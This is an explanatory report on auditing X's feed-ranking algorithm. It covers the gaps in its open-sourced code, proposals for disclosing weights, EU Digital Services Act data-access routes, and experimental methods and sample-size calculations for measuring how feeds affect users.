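Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the September 2025 version of the code repository that Twitter, now X, opened in 2023. It contains about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services, too many to read in full. The researchers therefore started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it, which they call a backwards walk.

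They used X's help pages and posts by its staff to list the components worth inspecting, then traced the connections between the feed and each one. Next came a reachability check. A repository can contain code that nothing uses any more, so they kept a component only if the feed's current code could call it. They followed every signal that a remaining component used until they either found its origin in the repository or reached something X had not released. They recorded each such gap as a *dead end* and graded the components by how much an outsider can inspect:

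- **Class I, fully inspectable.** X has published both the logic and the numbers. An example is the formula that converts an account's reputation score to a scale of 0 to 100.
- **Class II, parameter-dependent.** The logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere. The code reduces the scores of posts by strangers to 75%, for instance, but X can override that figure in the running system.
- **Class III, interface only.** The code requests a result from a service that X has not released. This is how posts receive labels from Grok, the large language model that X built into its recommender in 2025.
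- **Class IV, opaque.** Only a name appears. One example is an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can reach the feed by extra routes.

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for a user who does not follow the subscriber. About 35 sources supply posts by strangers, and settings outside the code determine how many each contributes (Class II). A rule fixed in the code requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old (Class I). An external model called Navi predicts 15 reactions to the reply (Class III), and the software combines these predictions using weights that X also keeps outside the code (Class II). Two reductions of 25%, one for strangers' posts and one for replies, leave 56.25% of the score, unless X has changed those values. An outsider can therefore see each step in scoring the reply but cannot calculate the score.

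The researchers found 13 dead ends in code that the 2025 feed can reach:

| What X did not release | Dead ends | What outsiders therefore cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The Navi and Phoenix ranking models | 2 | How the system predicts reactions, and how much a paid checkmark counts |
| The service that scores similarity of interests; the settings and data behind reputation scores | 2 | How much either affects ranking |
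| Grok's prompts and model; its label definitions; its topic codes | 3 | How a post comes to be labelled as spam or low quality |
| The source of the evergreen table; the contents of the evergreen video index | 2 | Who or what selects posts for extra distribution |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy verification marks | 1 | How accounts get them |
| The product behind the video carousel | 1 | How X chooses and ranks those videos |
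| The working values of 30 ranking weights | 1 | Which reactions the system rewards |
| The switches for Grok, Phoenix, the evergreen routes and logging | 1 | Which components run at all |

The missing weights are the most serious gap for anyone who wants to dispute the objective. All 30 default to zero in the repository, so the published formula, taken literally, gives every post the same score.

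The paid checkmark shows how a trade-off can become harder to see without necessarily going away. The 2025 feed no longer uses the multipliers that raised subscribers' posts in 2023, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status as an input. It may have learned to give subscribers a large advantage, a small one or none. Critics would have to test the model to find out, whereas they could quote the multipliers directly.

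Old code can mislead in the other direction. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters that the 2025 release does not define. The repository's July 2023 version defines all of them, but they belong to code that the 2025 feed does not use. They include 17 old engagement weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A journalist who came across the filters might report that X was secretly suppressing its rivals. The researchers acknowledge that they would have made such mistakes without the reachability check.

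### What Grok's part in ranking hides

If the Grok component is switched on, it attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam or violent and how much it resembles "slop". Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters are public, but the repository does not define spam or slop, because the assessment happens inside the model. An author whose post was removed from the feed could therefore find the line of code that removed it, but not the reason Grok marked it.

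A label's name does not reveal its criteria either. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of a "safety blocklist" for Meta's AI agent Muse that included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

One of Grok's labels classifies posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and the researchers found no filter or ranking step that uses it. The software can also log how many posts of each kind it showed to a particular user. This logging is off by default, and the released code doesn't show whether X turned it on or what X did with any records. This is grounds for asking X about political profiling, but not for accusing it of ranking posts by politics.

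Publishing Grok's prompts and the model itself would only partly help auditors. A language model can label the same post differently on a second run, and X stores and reuses the first label, so auditors would also need the stored label to check a particular decision.

### What the 2026 releases added

X published a separate, rewritten repository in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the older one. Their 13 dead ends therefore describe the older code, and anyone raising one against the newer system would first need to check that it is still there. Studies of past posts also need the version of the system that was in use when people wrote them. For their main analysis of posts from the 2024 election, Li and Gao therefore rebuilt the 2023 system.

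The January code kept the weighted sum, as xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* explains, but used a single Grok-based model to make the predictions. Unlike the 2023 release, it left out the weights, which X withheld "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said it gave people the false impression that they could use it for an audit. In the same article, Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz pointed out that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

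The release of 13 August 2026 addressed some of this criticism. Antipov lists additions including the working weights, the filters, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model, with synthetic data for experiments. The repository became 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people could run the ranker themselves and that X's engineers would consider changes submitted by the public. Twitter had also invited suggestions in 2023. Such an invitation falls short of contestation because X can ignore a submission without giving a reason.

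On Bekavac and Mayer's scale, publishing the weights moves the scoring formula from Class II to Class I, at least for the date of the release. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the ranking model's trained parameters among the things X withheld, along with some prompts, the advertising auction and several severity cutoffs, which X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. Outsiders can now see how X trains the model, but without the parameters they can't reproduce its predictions. They know that a reply counts for 5.0, but not whether the model gives post A a 4% or a 1% chance of a reply, so they can't calculate the post's score.

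As learned models replace written rules, reading a platform's code reveals less about bias. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that X's bias towards right-wing extremist content now lies in the trained model, which has learned to favour whatever attracts attention, and that populists attract a disproportionate share of it. This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be confirmed or refuted from the code, only by measuring what the feed shows.

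### Why published code cannot show what is running

Even if X published a complete repository, outsiders could not confirm that its servers run the same version. X can also change settings while the system is running and give different values to different groups of users. For example, X could publish a reply weight of 5.0 but keep 13.5 for a tenth of its users as an experiment. The published code would be genuine, but millions of people would see feeds ranked with a different weight.

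Published code also goes out of date. Elon Musk, the owner of X, said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. X opened the repository that month and has since made two substantial updates to it, in July 2023 and September 2025. A researcher who measured the feed in early 2025 could have compared it only with code from July 2023.

In July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The reviewers could establish whether the two match if they were able to inspect the software and settings on X's servers, run the same posts through the published code and the running system, and compare the results. They would also have to return unannounced, because on one visit they could confirm only what X was running that day.

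Until then, published code is most useful for forming precise questions. A researcher who has found the gap around subscription status can ask X for the same posts' scores with that status switched on and off, rather than for "information about the algorithm".

### Recording the reason as well as the number

A list of weights has no place for the reasons behind them. Three kinds of document could supply some of what is missing.

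The simplest disclosure is a dated change log. When X published its rewritten code in January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks with "comprehensive developer notes", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The notes for the May release, in xAI's *x-algorithm*, list new sources of posts and new information about each post, such as brand-safety signals and language codes. They help a researcher who sees the feed change in the same month. But the researcher can't tell from an entry such as "brand safety signals" what problem the addition was meant to solve or whose posts it might push down. Bekavac and Mayer would add to such releases a list of the code actually in use and version numbers that track the running system.

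Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed reward reports in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for systems that keep learning after launch. The developers write down what the system is meant to optimise, why they chose that goal, which assumptions they made and how they will judge the results. They update the report whenever the system or its effects change. For a feed, the first version might state that replies indicate good conversations. If surveys later showed that many replies were angry, the developers would have to revise that assumption openly or explain why they were keeping it. But the developers write the report themselves and can describe their goals as vaguely as they would in a notice.

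Cooper and Chapman, who work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington, explain that the institute's report *Better Feeds* asks platforms to disclose specific input data and weights in a consistent form, so that experts can compare platforms. Platforms would also publish samples of the public posts that spread furthest and attracted the most engagement. They would share combined results from long-term *holdouts*, groups of users whom a platform exempts from its design changes so that it can compare them with everyone else. Outsiders could then see whether a year of changes had left most users less satisfied than the holdout group.

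The holdout proposal is the most valuable of these for complaints about a poor proxy, because it measures results that a platform cannot explain away. It is less useful to the shopkeeper in the local feed, who has no account, so the platform would have to measure harm to non-users separately. Because holdouts compare whole packages of changes, they can show that a year's work made things worse but not which weight was responsible, so a log of individual decisions is still necessary.

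### Gaming and trade secrets

One of platforms' two main objections to disclosing this much is that people will use the information to game the ranking, and some do try. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians on native video and "reply loops" 15 days after X released its weights. In November X had to introduce labels for posts that fish for replies.

However, secrecy does not prevent this. After the January release, which contained no weights, a post with more than 350,000 views told people how to get the algorithm to rank their posts higher. Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from the code. Withholding the weights therefore made the advice less reliable but did not stop people from giving or following it. Secrecy probably also favours marketing agencies, which can run tests across many accounts, over ordinary authors.

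Platforms can make a published weight harder to exploit. On X, according to Antipov, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts only if that person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore achieve little, even though the report weight is public.

The objection is much stronger for the cutoffs in spam and abuse filters. If a filter blocks accounts that send more than 50 identical messages an hour, a spammer who knows the limit will send no more than 50. Bekavac and Mayer accept that fully disclosing such cutoffs would help coordinated groups evade the rules. X's decision in August to publish its weights but blank out severity cutoffs seems about right. X could still publish what each filter is for and how often it makes mistakes.

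The other objection is that weights are trade secrets. Companies do treat them as confidential, and test results could reveal commercially sensitive facts, such as how much revenue a change brought in. But a rival that copied X's weights would still lack its trained model and user data, and X itself published the weights under a licence that lets others reuse them. The case for secrecy is stronger for revenue figures and unreleased experiments, which a platform could show to a regulator or auditor instead of publishing them. It should at least say publicly what it has withheld and why. Otherwise, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders cannot judge whether an omission is justified.

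### A disclosure entry for one weight

An entry for a single weight could fit on half a page. The platform and its test results in this example are invented, but the weights come from the example of posts A and B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Value** | 5.0 for a predicted reply, down from 13.5. The like weight stays at 0.5. Replies now supply 18% of an average post's positive points, down from 37%. |
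| **Date** | In force for all users since 2 March 2026. Next review by 2 September 2026. |
| **Purpose** | To promote conversations that readers are glad to have seen. The old weight also promoted arguments that readers regretted. |
| **Alternatives tested** | 13.5, 8.0, 5.0 and 3.0, each on a random 1% of users for six weeks. |
| **Known effects** | Readers regretted 12% of posts at 13.5, 9% at 5.0 and 8.8% at 3.0. Compared with 13.5, new authors received 4% fewer replies at 5.0 and 15% fewer at 3.0. Time in the app fell by 2% at 5.0. Effects on people without an account: not measured. |
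| **Approved by** | Head of feed ranking, 24 February 2026. The team that works with creators objected because of the effect on new authors. |

Some people wrongly concluded from X's report weight that one report cancels 468 likes. The share of points in the first row helps prevent that mistake. The effects show why the platform stopped at 5.0, since at 3.0 readers would have had very few additional regrets prevented and new authors would have lost far more replies.

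People could now challenge the same decision on different grounds. An association of new authors could argue that a 4% loss is too much, and ask why the platform did not lower the weight only for hostile replies. Readers could object that 9% is still a lot of regret. The shopkeeper could point out that nobody measured the effect on people without an account. All of them would know who made the decision and when the platform must review it.

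A platform could still choose a flattering survey question or leave out an alternative that performed better. It should therefore complete the entry before launch and keep every earlier version, so that it can't change its reasons after a complaint. An auditor with access to the original test results could then check the entry against them.

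## Getting data and measuring what the feed does

Someone who suspects that a high reply weight fills feeds with angry arguments has to count those arguments. This requires either platform records or copies of what people saw, and there are five main ways to get them.

| Route | Who can use it | How long it takes | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data, under Article 40(4) of the DSA | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | About 80 working days for a decision, then talks with the platform | Strict conditions and little practice so far |
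| Public data, under Article 40(12) of the DSA | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Depends on the platform; X once took seven months to refuse | Refusals, quotas and missing posts |
| A personal access request under data protection law | Anyone whose personal data the platform holds | One month, or three for a complex request | Covers one person, and only what the platform stored |
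| Data that users donate | Anyone who can recruit volunteers and protect their data | As long as recruitment takes | Few people volunteer, and they may be unusual |
| Disclosure in a lawsuit | The parties to the case | Often years | Courts limit it and may keep the documents confidential |

### Internal data for vetted researchers

Only the platform has the results of its experiments, the scores it gave to past posts and the labels it used to rank some of them lower. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request such data from very large online platforms. They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most of these platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

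Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks, and may not use the data for anything else. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.

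In July 2025, the European Commission adopted a delegated act that added detailed rules. Platforms describe their data in catalogues, so researchers can see what exists. Platforms can also suggest how to provide access, but the coordinator decides, according to the text on EUR-Lex. A platform has 15 days after receiving a request to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, explains that mediation may follow and that in Ireland the platform may be able to challenge the whole request.

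One of the first applications shows how demanding this is. The legal scholar Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They requested data to study how paid influencers and livestreams on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election, including public posts that were hard to retrieve and internal data such as user reports and moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was only advisory. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven conditions.

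In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the mistakes they made in applying for data. Although all the applicants worked at universities, they failed to prove their eligibility because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They also gave too little detail to justify the data and time periods they requested. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

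The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026), so the route had produced no data almost seven months after it opened. It may well improve as regulators publish guidance, but a challenger who needs evidence this year should not rely on it alone.

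A good request is narrow. For example, a researcher could ask for the results of every experiment in the first half of 2026 that changed the reply weight, including how many posts users reported in each group. A request for "all data on replies" would probably fail. The DSA does not name source code, but Bekavac and Mayer note that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. The shopkeeper mocked in a local feed can't apply, and would have to interest a university team in similar harm across many towns.

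### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data on a platform. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells them to consider this option before seeking vetted status. This option is simpler, but the company they want to study decides whether to give them access.

Researchers who sue a platform for data can win too late to study the election they asked about. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, asked X for access to data in April 2024 to study political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, and the organisation sued in February 2025, the month of the election. Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that a court ruled X should have granted access. X then also refused access for research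 on Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the organisation should have sued in Ireland, and the organisation won only on appeal.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to data, about €45 million for the blue checkmark and €35 million for the advertising archive, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, list four failures behind the €40 million: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting data themselves. X had cited confidentiality, but it sold equivalent access to anyone who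 paid $5,000 a month.

X responded with a plan that promised faster screening, free access and contract terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically from the site). The board of national coordinators considered the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July 2026 but clarified several points that X must respect. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

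X is trying to have the fine annulled. Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports that X's companies and Musk filed three actions at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. The official notice of one, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), sets out eight arguments by X.AI Holdings. In three of them, the company disputes that it is liable for X at all. The seventh matters most to researchers, because in it the company accuses the Commission of reading duties into Article 40(12) that the text does not contain. If the Court agrees, other platforms could also give researchers less data.

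On 24 September the US government applied to join the case on X's side. It objects mainly to the Commission's reach over American companies and to its treatment of Musk and his other companies as part of the provider (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The next day the Commission said it was "ready to defend" the fine (BNN Bloomberg, *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine after U.S. seeks to join*, 2026). An action at the General Court does not automatically suspend a decision, so X still has to carry out its plan while it waits for a judgment.

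### What the research interfaces leave out

Researchers who get access may still receive a distorted sample. Bekavac and Palmieri describe an audit of Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The auditors ran test accounts, recorded every post and piece of data the platforms sent them, and then requested the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces.

On Instagram, the interface excluded accounts with too few followers, which removed 49.35% of the posts the test accounts had received. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. The interface also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok sends to a web browser. The missing items included moderation labels and signs that the platform had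 reduced a post's reach, the details that someone studying a ranking needs most.

Losses like these can bias a result as well as shrink the sample. Suppose a feed showed 1,000 posts, 200 of them political, and a few weeks later 40% of the political posts and 15% of the others had disappeared. The interface would return 120 political posts and 680 others, so a researcher would conclude that politics made up 15% of the feed when it made up 20%.

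In October 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to data, as Bellissens reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta denied breaking the rules. TikTok argued that looser safeguards could conflict with data protection law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. That concern has some force for private or deleted posts, but it is much weaker for posts that a platform is currently recommending to millions of strangers.

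Researchers need an independent copy of the feed to find such gaps, so X's promise to remove its contractual ban on scraping may turn out to be its most useful one. But X could still block scrapers by technical means, which the promise doesn't cover.

### Access requests, donations and lawsuits

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask any company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A user of X could ask for the interests X has inferred about them, a record of the posts it showed them and any predictions it has stored. The request is free, and the company normally has a month to reply, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. People without an account can also ask, so the shopkeeper could request the data the local feed holds about them.

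A platform's reply to one user's data request shows little about a feed that serves millions, and it can't include scores the platform has deleted. The platform may also withhold material that would reveal too much about other people. If the reply looks incomplete, the user can complain to a data protection authority, but that takes more time.

In a data donation, many users pool their data by giving researchers the files they have downloaded from a platform, or by installing software that copies their feed. Downloaded files cover months or years of past activity, but they may list only what users did and not what the feed showed them. A browser extension records posts in the order they appeared, though only from the day the volunteer installs it, and usually only on a computer rather than a phone.

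Donated feeds would suit the shopkeeper's case. If 200 of the town's users donated a week of their feeds and a post mocking the shop appeared in 90 of those feeds, the shopkeeper would have evidence of the post's reach that no platform interface offers. The volunteers should not all be the shopkeeper's friends, since friends may follow the accounts that discuss the shop. Researchers also have to protect other people whose posts appear in the donated feeds.

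A lawsuit can uncover internal documents that the other routes miss, such as messages in which staff discuss why they chose a weight. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. European courts generally order narrower disclosure. In collective actions by consumer organisations, an EU directive lets a court order a company to produce evidence if the organisation has already presented the evidence it could reasonably obtain. Challengers therefore usually need some measurements of their own before a court will help them get more evidence.

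### Test accounts

Researchers can avoid asking anyone for data by creating accounts and recording what the platform shows them. The term for these is sock puppets. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, used this method before the 2022 US midterm elections:

1. They chose ten candidates in five close Senate races, one Democrat and one Republican in each, and created two accounts to follow each candidate.
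2. Twice a day, each account followed six more people. One account in each pair picked from the people whom its existing contacts had reposted, and the other from Twitter's own suggestions.
3. The accounts never posted, liked or replied to anything.
4. The researchers recorded both the ranked and the date-ordered feed of each account and compared their content.

Twitter restricted two of the 20 accounts, so the researchers analysed 18. Whom an account followed usually influenced what it saw more than the ranking did, but the ranked feed shifted what left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts saw slightly to the right. It also showed right-leaning and neutral accounts more posts containing election rumours.

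The researchers controlled what each account did, so they could rule out the accounts' own likes as the cause of the shift. Test accounts are also quick to set up, put nobody's private data at risk, and can show what a new or passive user is likely to receive.

Test accounts are a poor guide to what a person with ten years of likes sees. Passive accounts are less artificial than they sound, since Duskin and colleagues cite research in which three-quarters of Twitter's users typically posted nothing in a month. But even silent users pause over some posts and skip others, and X's published formula has since begun to count those pauses. A script that scrolls at a steady speed therefore sends the recommender a signal that hardly any human would. Test accounts also cannot be satisfied, offended or persuaded, so they provide no evidence about how a feed affects people.

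### Ranked and date-ordered feeds of the same person

Comparing two feeds from the same real user avoids some of these problems. Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected each person's ranked feed and the chronological feed they would have seen at the same time. The researchers then asked participants how posts from both feeds made them feel and whether they wanted to see those posts.

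The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts that attacked the reader's political opponents. Participants did not prefer the political posts selected for them by the ranking. This is close to ideal evidence for a complaint about a poor proxy.

The researchers also examined what would happen if the feed ranked posts by these stated preferences. Angry and hostile posts became less common, but the new ranking might have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer views from the other side. A challenger who proposes replacing engagement with stated preference should expect a platform to raise this objection, and should also measure the effect.

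*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reused the data to find out which accounts gained from the ranking. Over three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. Musk's posts appeared in 94 of these 376 people's date-ordered feeds and in 179 of their ranked ones. The *New York Times* appeared in 56 date-ordered feeds but in no more than 34 ranked ones.

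Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than left-leaning accounts, whichever party the reader supported. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and what kind of verification it had. The study therefore doesn't show that Twitter boosted accounts for being conservative. The results fit better with a ranking that rewarded agitation and closeness to the owner, which happened to benefit conservative accounts more. People could still object to Twitter rewarding those things.

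The date-ordered feed in such a comparison may also reflect the recommender's influence. It contains only what followed accounts post or repost, and the user may have found some of those accounts through earlier recommendations. The comparison will miss any influence that is present in both feeds.

### Reranking by browser extension

Browser extensions can change a feed as well as record it. The platform sends a batch of posts to the browser, and the extension scores and reorders them by its own rule before the user sees them. This lets researchers test a different ranking on real people without asking the platform for permission.

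*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. For ten days, the extension showed some randomly chosen participants fewer of these posts and others more. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of the posts made the ratings warmer by more than two points, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers detected no difference in these effects between the parties.

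Two points is a small change for one person, though it took only ten days and involved only one kind of post. Because people were randomly assigned to see more or less of this content, the result is strong evidence that it affects how they feel about opponents. It does not show how much of the content X's own ranking adds. The comparison of feeds is better evidence for that.

An extension generally works only in a desktop browser, can move only the posts that the platform has sent, and leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. If X demoted hostile posts for all users, the people who write them would lose much of their audience, and some would probably write differently. A ten-day experiment on 1,256 people cannot measure that response, so the effect of a platform-wide change could be larger or smaller.

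### Experiments that switch the whole ranking on or off

The largest experiments of this kind used to require the platform's cooperation. Twitter's researchers, working with academics, randomly assigned about two million users to date-ordered feeds. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to date-ordered feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Many readers took this as a sign that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

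Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a reason to doubt that reading. Theirs is the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which turning on X's ranked feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. They ran it in the summer of 2023 without X's help, by paying people to use one of the two feeds that X already offered:

1. A survey company recruited active X users in the US and asked which feed they normally used. About 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the date-ordered one.
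2. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of the two feeds, whatever they had used before.
3. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people answered questions about their use of X and their political views.
4. Some participants also let an extension record the first 100 posts in each feed, and 2,387 let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

The study contains two experiments. In one, the researchers compared people who had used the date-ordered feed and turned ranking on with those who left it off. In the other, they compared people who had used the ranked feed and turned ranking off with those who left it on.

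| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Only the four differences in the middle column are statistically significant. The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, to avoid picking out a few chance results. Switching the ranking on moved this index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This is a modest shift, since a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ. Switching the ranking on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how they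 felt about the two parties.

These figures compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them, but some participants used the other feed. About 85% said they had complied most or all of the time. If that share was the same in both groups and the rest used the other feed throughout, use of the ranked feed differed between the groups by only 70 percentage points. The effect on people who followed their instructions would then be about 0.12 ÷ 0.70, or 0.17 standard deviations.

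Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while the ranking is on. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and its users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after switching to the date-ordered feed, so the activists' posts still appeared there. At the end, 11.7% of people new to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed with the date-ordered feed.

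This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments involved different people. Those who switched the ranking on came from the minority who had been using date order, perhaps often by choice, and they may react more strongly to a ranked feed than others. Sample size doesn't explain the missing effect in the last column, since that experiment had three times as many participants as the other.

A randomised experiment on users gives a challenger the best evidence that a feed changes what people think or do. But Gauthier and colleagues tested the entire ranking used in 2023, so their result, like one from a holdout, can't show whether the reply weight caused the effect.

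### Why the results differ

Some studies appear to contradict each other because they answer different questions. Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they switched off Meta's ranking, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when they switched off X's, so the two studies agree on that comparison. A platform that cites the Meta study as evidence that its ranking has no political effect confuses the effect of leaving a ranked feed with the effect of joining one.

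Piccardi and colleagues' experiment changed people's feelings about the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues' did not. The first moved only hostile posts. The second replaced the whole feed, and some of the changes may have cancelled each other out. The experiments also ran in different years with different participants. Some attitudes also change more easily than others. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, whereas political identity could take much longer.

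Platforms can also change conditions during a study. Duskin and colleagues cite evidence that temporary measures Facebook used in 2020 may have reduced untrustworthy content in its ranked feed. If so, the Meta experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less untrustworthy content than usual. Outsiders can partly guard against this problem by recording the feed throughout the study and stating the period each claim covers.

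Whether a ranked feed appears to increase abuse can depend on whether researchers measure abusive posts as a share of the feed or as a total. In one experiment that Duskin and colleagues describe, abusive posts made up a smaller share of Twitter's ranked feed than of the date-ordered one, yet people with the ranked feed saw more abuse in total. The platform and its critics could therefore each cite a true figure that supports their side. The total probably matters more to someone who receives abuse, but the share is a better measure of what the ranking selects. Researchers should choose between the two before they see the data and explain their choice.

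### How many posts and people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether hostile posts make up 20% of one group's feeds and 22% of another's. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and they want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of posts they need from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

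Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3316 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 posts per group. To detect a difference half as large, they would need roughly four times as many posts.

This assumes that each post is a separate piece of evidence. But posts in one person's feed resemble each other, because someone who follows angry accounts will see many angry posts. The *intra-user correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (each user's posts are all alike). If each user supplies m posts, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 posts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so they need about 22,400 posts from about 450 users in each group.

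| Posts from each user | Multiplier | Posts per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 12,700 | 630 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 22,400 | 450 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 38,700 | 390 |

Collecting 100 posts per user instead of 50 reduces the number of users needed in each group by only about 60. Even with unlimited posts per user, the researchers would need at least 325 users per group. Readers therefore can't judge a study's precision from a headline such as "we analysed a million posts" unless they also know how many people the posts came from.

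The same calculation shows that a study with few test accounts can miss large changes. With two groups of nine accounts and the same correlation of 0.05, researchers could collect posts for years and still not reliably detect a rise from 20% to anything below about 33%.

They can do much better by taking both feeds from the same people, as Milli and colleagues did. A person who follows angry accounts will tend to have more hostile posts in both feeds, which cancels out in the comparison. If this tendency affected both feeds equally, about 125 users with 50 posts from each feed would be enough. In practice the effect won't be exactly equal, so a careful team would recruit more users.

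Recruiting people to donate their feeds is the hard part. Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra pay to install their extension, and about one in eight ran it. At that rate, a study that needs 900 donated feeds would have to approach about 7,200 people who had already agreed to take part in research.

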